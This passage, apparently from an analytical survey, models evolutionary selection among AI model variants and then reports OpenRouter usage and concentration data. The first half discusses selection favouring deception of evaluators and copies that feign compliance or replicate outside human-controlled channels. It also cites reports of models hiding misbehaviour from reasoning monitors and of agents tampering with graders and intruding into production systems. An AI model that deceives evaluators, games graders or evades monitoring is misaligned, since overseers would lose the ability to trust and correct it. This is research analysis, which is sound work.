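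If locking holds and fitness has an upper bound, average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable design can approach. Suppose that value is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation, and all their descendants stay in that group. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9, because its members either have fitness of 1.9 or less, or are fitter but lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to 2.

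Selection on a deployment metric is competitive exclusion by score. It does not determine how the survivors behave, because many different programs may have a fitness near the maximum. Harris shows that if the average benefit of programs at a given fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected benefit converges to the average benefit at maximum fitness. Whether that average is good depends on which designs reach maximum fitness.

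The result also fails in two cases that matter for safety. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a near-zero share of them may be too large. And if fitness has no upper bound, bad designs can keep coming back. A new design may be so much fitter than earlier ones that its offspring, including the many that turn out badly, immediately dominate the population. With η = 0.1, almost 90 percent of the population can repeatedly have a fitness of zero, even as the average fitness grows without limit.

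Harris's result on deception follows from the convergence theorem. Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate the program. If the two parts evolve independently, fitness is highest when both are at their maximum. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population converges to that highest fitness, and so to the most deception as well as the most capability.

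Deception can spread even when its reward is small. Suppose that capability adds up to 1.5 to fitness and deception adds up to 0.1. A fully deceptive program then leaves 1.6 copies for every 1.5 left by an equally capable honest one. Starting from 1 percent of the population, the deceptive program reaches half of it in about 71 generations.

The assumption of independence is most open to challenge. If deceiving evaluators used up effort that would otherwise go into capability, no program could have the maximum of both, and the highest total might include little deception. Harris gives no evidence on whether this trade-off exists. But a program could also use its capability to deceive better, in which case the two would rise together.

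Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading people. They could still gain by exploiting flaws in the automated scoring, as Harris acknowledges, so the remedy removes only the pressure to mislead people. Lo and Zhao describe an incident that suggests the remaining pressure can be strong. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face. Many useful services, such as personal advice, also have no objective score on which to base reproduction.

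The model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategy, and merging of designs. It also assumes that a program does not adjust its designs to how people behave, though a program capable of deceiving evaluators might well do so.

### One survivor with mixed behaviour

Even a population with a single surviving variant can behave in more than one way. Lo and Zhao study lineages of AI copies that share parameters and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either performs a service for people, which reduces its own replication, or uses all its resources to replicate. They call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. A lineage's type is the probability f that one of its copies takes the aligned action. New copies inherit f, so types compete like variants.

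Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, for example through a fault in shared hardware. Copies then need someone to restore them, and people prefer to restore those that have been useful. If a failure occurs with probability p per cycle, the aligned action costs a fraction c of normal growth, and people restore aligned copies only, the type that grows fastest in the long run has

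f = p/c

or f = 1 if p/c is larger than that. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, the best type takes the aligned action half of the time. In this example, a self-directed copy doubles in a normal cycle, an aligned copy multiplies by 1.8, and each restored copy continues as one copy:

| Probability of the aligned action | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, cycle with a failure | Long-run growth factor per cycle |
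|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.760 |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.777 |
| 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.768 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.748 |

The last column is a geometric mean, as in Harris's lineage exponent. A completely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. A completely aligned one gives up growth in every cycle for protection it needs in only one of 20. The mixed type gives up less growth for partial protection, and in the long run it excludes the other types. Half of its copies' actions are still self-directed, which a count of surviving variants would not show.

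The mixture depends on people being able to tell the two kinds of copy apart and on the lineage needing their help. If failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and alignment puts copies at a 10 percent disadvantage, selection favours no alignment at all unless people direct their help correctly more than about 86 percent of the time. In the same example, alignment disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, however carefully people choose which copies to help. If extra rewards for aligned copies in normal cycles offset the disadvantage, selection favours complete alignment even without failures.

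Finally, copies must act independently. If all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. This also makes alignment easier to lose. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, independent copies keep some alignment until the lineage can restore itself about half as well as people can. Copies that act in unison switch to complete self-direction before the lineage can restore itself even a sixth as well. Independence is a strong assumption because copies of one model have identical parameters, though they do work for different users on different tasks.

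Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of these quantities, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves and that people gave no rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9 percent of them. The ranges were illustrative rather than estimates, so this figure is not a real-world probability. But it indicates that the mechanism needs a combination of fairly frequent failures, accurate judgment and alignment that puts a variant at little disadvantage.

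### Penalties and what follows them

People can also penalise self-directed copies directly, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types under such a rule: copies that ignore it, copies that comply, copies that only appear to comply, and copies that replicate outside the channels people control. In their example, complying reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, appearing to comply reduces it by 15 percent, and replicating outside those channels reduces it by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. Copies that genuinely comply grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's growth. Below that range, copies that ignore the rule grow faster. Above it, mistaken penalties slow compliant copies so much that those that only appear to comply outgrow them.

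Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as evidence that this can happen. When the researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, models under strong training pressure hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

If penalties do establish genuine alignment and the company or regulator then lifts them, selection moves the population towards whichever type the new conditions favour. The earlier penalties affect only each type's starting share. If people no longer favour aligned copies in any way, the least aligned type present takes over. If alignment reduces the number of copies a lineage produces each cycle by 5 percent, and failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8 percent of its initial value in 50 cycles.

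If people still restore aligned copies preferentially, the change can be much slower. Lo and Zhao prove that the average time for a better type to overtake another is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by the difference between their growth rates. In the example with p = 0.05, if the type with f = 0.5 starts with one copy for every thousand of the type with f = 0.25, it needs an average of at least 690 cycles to catch up. That is more than 170 years even if each cycle takes only three months.

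Their simulations of a population after the end of restrictions show the same delay. In the three cases they followed, selection moved the aligned share towards 48, 20 and 38 percent. But over the first 50 cycles, which they count as one human generation, the average aligned share was at least 87 percent in every case. The population typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to come close to its final mixture. Anyone who checked in the first few decades would have found mostly aligned behaviour, although selection was already reducing it.

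## What records of model use show

Simulated populations can run for thousands of cycles, but commercial language models have been on sale for only a few years. The most detailed public records of their use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. Researchers can use its logs to check whether use is concentrating on the highest-scoring models, and whether use of the others dwindles to nothing or levels off.

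### The effective number of variants

The number of variants still in use is a poor measure of concentration, because a variant with one user counts as much as the leader. Ecologists and economists instead square each variant's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. This gives the *effective number of variants*, the number of equally common variants that would be just as concentrated. For the three variants that settled at 9.0, 24.5 and 66.5 percent under a shared limit, the squared shares add up to 0.51, so the effective number is about 2. Under competitive exclusion, the effective number falls to 1.

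The answer depends on what counts as a variant. Suppose one company's only model gets 60 percent of all use, and another company's only model gets the other 40 percent. The effective number of models and the effective number of companies are both 1.9. If the first company then splits its use evenly among six versions, the effective number of models rises to 4.5, while the effective number of companies stays at 1.9.

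### The OpenRouter study

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter data up to November 2025, covering more than 100 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The platform then offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. For each request, OpenRouter logs the model, provider, time, number of tokens and whether the model used a tool. The researchers never saw the text itself, but OpenRouter's classifier labelled a sample of about 0.25 percent of requests by subject.

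The researchers work for OpenRouter and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They conclude that the market is "structurally plural", which suits OpenRouter because it sells access to many models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. The logs leave out models that people run on their own machines, direct contracts with developers, and apps such as ChatGPT. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) licensed OpenRouter's account-level data up to April 2026, and they estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the platform handles about 2 percent of the tokens that models process worldwide.

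By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens, which Aubakirova and colleagues described as an equilibrium, but the open-weight share had risen to 48 percent by April 2026. Two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no model handled more than a quarter.

Programming grew from 11 percent of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of that time. More than half of the tokens from open-weight models went to roleplay, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users choose these models partly because they have fewer content filters. This is the closest these logs come to evidence about less aligned variants, but it is weak because nobody tested the explanation and a model with fewer filters may still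 serve its user well.

Some groups of early users stayed much longer than later ones. About 40 percent of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active on that model five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think that people tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem. But these were the most loyal groups. In Borri and colleagues' data, only about 5 percent of the accounts that tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week.

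Across models, price was barely related to use, with a 10 percent lower price going with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more tokens. However, this comparison mixes cheap models that few people want with expensive ones that many do, so it can't show what happens when one model's price changes. In autumn 2026, MiniMax began charging for its M3.1 Flash model, and weekly use fell from 13.7 trillion to 6.2 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. Use also shifted toward cheaper models that year. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending rose only 7.6-fold between January and November, because the average price per token fell 83 percent.

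### Companies, models and fine-tunes

Borri and colleagues give the sum of squared shares at the start of 2024 and in April 2026. As effective numbers, their figures are:

| Measure of use | Models, start of 2024 | Models, April 2026 | Developers, start of 2024 | Developers, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.6 | 37.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Tokens | 9.5 | 30.0 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Spending | 10.3 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

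Requests and tokens spread out over many more models, but spending did not, and it became much more concentrated among developers. Much of the difference comes from one company, Anthropic. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 42 percent of OpenRouter's revenue but only 11 percent of its tokens in late May 2026. On November 30, however, Google's models attracted more spending than Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

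The spread of tokens across models also reversed within months. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. The Chinese version, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), adds that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, accounted for 65 trillion of them, or 31 percent. That share alone keeps the effective number of models below 10.5, and the shares of the other leading models lower it to about nine. The comparison with April is rough because the public rankings include free models, while Borri and colleagues describe their data as paid requests.

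DeepSeek's model owes its position to its quality and also, according to DoNews, to its low price and the way DeepSeek released it. The new version kept the old one's address for requests, so developers could switch without changing their code. Tokens are therefore concentrating on a cheap model that was easy to adopt, while most of the money goes to more expensive ones. If the deployment metric is capability, the model that scores best is not the most used one.

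Fine-tunes are harder to follow because most of them run outside any marketplace, so Hugging Face downloads are the usual substitute for records of use. Mistral's family accounted for 57 percent of new derivative models at its peak in December 2023, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). A share that large limits the effective number of families to about three, however many separate fine-tunes there are. Alibaba's Qwen has since become the leading family. Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models tend to drift from supporting several languages towards English only, so more fine-tunes don't necessarily fill more niches.

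Total downloads never go down, so they can hide a model's disappearance from use. Meta's models still rank second, with 476 million downloads. But *The ATOM Report* finds that Meta's share of tokens on inference platforms, which run models for paying customers, fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Copying errors need long chains of modification to accumulate, and models from such chains get few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models at least two rounds of modification from the original account for 7 percent of downloads.

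### Retirement and turnover

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's abilities do not change after release, so any loss of share comes from changes around it. After the first month, the median *frontier* version (one ranked in the top tenth for capability at release) lost half of its share of revenue in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. A year later, it had about 4 percent of that share left.

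On this marketplace, companies mostly retire versions long after this decline, when buyers have already left. The median service life of 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral was 16 months. Companies typically announced a retirement after 11 months, when the version had 2.5 percent of its peak share, and it had about 1 percent by the time they shut it down.

The record of GPT-4o's use shows how much a variant's survival depends on who chooses the model. On OpenRouter, where users choose, GPT-4o reached 18 percent of revenue but had fallen below 1 percent a year after its launch in May 2024. In ChatGPT, where OpenAI sets the default, most people were still using it in August 2025.

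Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 12 percent of OpenRouter's buyers reconsider each week which version to use. At that rate, more than 40 percent of use comes up for competition every month, compared with 10 percent in the earlier example of turnover. Companies that have tested a model thoroughly for their own systems probably switch more slowly.

### Which mechanism fits

The mechanisms imply different outcomes for a version that stays the same while others compete with it. Under a shared limit without turnover, its use never falls, and its share stops changing once growth stops. With turnover or different carrying capacities, it loses ground to a better rival at a steady rate, even in a market that isn't growing. In its own niche, it settles at a stable share of that task. Under the logit rule, which depends only on current scores, it loses share only while the gap in scores is widening.

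Nobody can yet check whether shares freeze when growth stops, because use is still growing. OpenRouter's weekly tokens increased 29-fold in the year to November 2026. But versions do lose use in absolute terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Growth alone could explain this only if the platform's revenue had quadrupled in those four weeks. The older DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 37 percent fewer tokens in the 30 days to early December 2026 than in the 30 days before, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

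Market growth still accounts for much of the typical decline in share. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue had fallen by only 8 percent, because the market had grown about twelvefold. That makes the shared-limit model look better than it should. The sample excludes versions withdrawn within the year, and OpenRouter grew faster than the AI companies themselves. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

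The logit rule fits the declines best. It implies that a version's share falls at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability, times the speed at which rivals improve, times the share of the market that the version doesn't have. With Zhang and colleagues' estimates, the rule predicts that a frontier version will lose 94 percent of its share to competitors in a year, and the measured loss is 92 percent. This agreement isn't automatic, because they estimated the sensitivity by comparing versions on sale in the same week and measured the decline separately by following each version over time.

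They repeated the test for twelve kinds of task. These are the results for six of them:

| Task | Portion of tokens | Share lost per week, measured | Share lost per week, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Technology | 21.7% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Science | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Roleplay | 9.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Translation | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.1% |

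Individual predictions are off by a fair amount, but the errors roughly cancel out across all twelve tasks. Turnover with a fixed advantage could also produce a steady decline, since one can choose the size of the advantage to match the data, whereas the logit formula has no parameters left to adjust.

The shape of the decline is also evidence against an advantage that accumulates. If each week's score gap multiplied the shares, and rivals kept improving at a constant pace, losses would speed up as the gap widened. A version that started level with its average rival and lost half of its share in 12 weeks would keep only about one part in 65,000 after 48. The median frontier version keeps a few percent. This calculation is not from Zhang and colleagues, and it ignores slow switching, but the difference is very large.

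The table gives little evidence of niches for individual versions. Frontier versions held their share only in translation, where Zhang and colleagues suspect that new users were still arriving for most of the first year. Applications also do not keep an old version for the work it already does. Within a given application, a frontier version loses share about three quarters as fast as it does across the platform.

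Developers hold their positions much better than individual models do. In the data from Borri and colleagues, 35 percent of the ten most-used models by tokens were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 85 percent of the developers. A company can keep a niche such as coding as long as it keeps replacing its old models with new ones. The logs don't record what an answer was worth to the user, so they can't be used to test Raghavan's explanation, in which weaker models survive because duplicate answers lose value.

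Borri and colleagues also found that only 36 percent of applications use two or more models, and that the median application sends all its tokens to one. A typical application therefore settles on one model, but many models survive on the platform because different applications choose different ones.

It is still unclear whether old versions would eventually disappear if releases stopped. Under the logit rule, each would keep a small share, whereas an accumulating advantage would keep shrinking the shares of the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues found 310 four-week periods in which a version faced no new rival of comparable ability. Its share fell by about 21 percent on average in those periods, almost as much as the 23 percent after a rival's release. An accumulating advantage could explain this decline, but buyers were also still moving to models released earlier, because they take about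 five and a half weeks to make half of their response to a new release. Distinguishing the logit rule from an accumulating advantage would require a pause in releases of several months, and leading versions have faced a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks.
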